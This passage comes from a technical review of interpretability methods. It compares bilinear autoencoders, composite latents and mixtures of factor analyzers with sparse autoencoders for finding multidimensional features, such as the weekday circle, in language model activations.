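Learning a subspace may help with rare features in another way, because a group can learn the same subspace from every occurrence of a feature, whichever value the feature takes. If the feature is instead split among 100 equally used latents that fire one at a time, it must occur about 519 times on average before each latent has fired once. A feature active on one token in a million occurs only about 300 times in the training text of the GPT-2 SAEs. Dalili and Mahdavi point to the same potential advantage when they compare how much data the two approaches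 need.

### Bilinear autoencoders

Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, change what a latent can measure. An ordinary latent computes one weighted sum of the activation's coordinates and fires if the result is large enough. A bilinear latent multiplies two such sums:

z = (l · x)(r · x)

Here l and r are learned directions. Adding several bilinear latents can produce an expression such as x₁² + x₂², which is constant on a circle. One combined latent can therefore respond to all seven days of the week, while an ordinary latent must respond more strongly to one side of the circle. The autoencoder learns by reconstructing the products of all pairs of coordinates in the activation.

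Dooms and Gauderis trained one with 16,384 latents on layer 18 of Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model. They used its weights to find latents that interact strongly, combined these ten at a time, and extracted the three most important dimensions of each combination. They inspected about 50 candidates, and roughly half showed some nonlinear structure. Their published examples include a triangle for different senses of "new" and an off-centre circle for the first digits of a year.

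This is a far higher success rate than in the other searches, but the standards were different.

| Search | Groups inspected or screened | Accepted | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder direction, GPT-2 | about 500 | 3 | Recognisable ring |
| Decoder direction, Mistral 7B | about 2,000 | 2 | Recognisable ring |
| Simplexes, Gemma-2-9B | 1,280 | 13 | Good fit to a simplex |
| Bilinear autoencoder, Qwen3-0.6B | about 50 | about 25 | Visible nonlinear structure |

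A cloud can look nonlinear without being irreducible. A fan of one-dimensional features does, for example, and Dooms and Gauderis say that some of their examples may be like this. They also picked the most interesting plots for publication. The table is more useful for judging how much the standard of acceptance matters than for estimating how many features each model has.

The method avoids clustering by angle and finds candidates without choosing a body of text. But the default training run used only about 8 million tokens, so a feature active on one token in a million would occur about eight times. This puts rare features at an even greater disadvantage than in the GPT-2 SAEs. Reducing each candidate to three dimensions for the plots also brings back the preference for simple shapes.

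In *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, Dooms, Gauderis and two colleagues train an autoencoder that learns which directions to combine. Each "composite" latent combines a small number of directions from a shared set, because only 0.1% of the possible connections are allowed. Some of the resulting structures are much less familiar than a ring of weekdays. One latent places uses of "drug" between coffee, smoking and alcohol, and another separates uses of "said" by context.

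Composite latents reconstructed activations better than single-direction ones in every layer tested. The researchers take this as evidence that multidimensional structure is common, but some improvement would be expected in any case, because a composite latent can do everything a single-direction latent can and more.

Their candidates also vary from one autoencoder to another. When the researchers changed only the sparsity penalty, individual latents agreed by 15% to 50%, while the overall subspaces agreed by more than 90% at similar levels of sparsity. Another autoencoder may therefore divide the same shape differently. The researchers leave interventions to future work, so we don't yet know whether the model uses these shapes.

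### Regions instead of directions

*From Directions to Regions* (2026) uses a mixture of factor analyzers instead of a dictionary of directions. This statistical model divides the space of activations into regions, each with a centre and a few directions in which activations vary around it. These directions give each region its own subspace, so there are no separate latents to group.

Describing activations by region removes the need to cluster latents but makes it harder to separate features that occur together. An SAE describes an activation as a sum, so it can use the same latents for "Monday" in a contract and in a recipe. A region describes the whole activation, including the kind of text, and might cover only Mondays in contracts. Bhalla and colleagues prove a related limit for dictionaries that rebuild activations by blending fixed points. If two features are always present together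 and lie in perpendicular subspaces, no set of points that rebuilds the activations accurately can lie close to just one of them.

Regions could also split up the weekday circle. The days form seven separate patches, so the model might give each one its own region. The ring would then appear only in the arrangement of the seven centres, and finding it would require clustering the regions.

Bhalla and colleagues tested a mixture of factor analyzers on Llama-3.1-8B. It explained about 55% of the variance in the activations, compared with more than 85% for the SAEs they kept for their main analysis. A search based on that mixture would therefore start without almost half of the variance, which could easily include a faint or rare feature.
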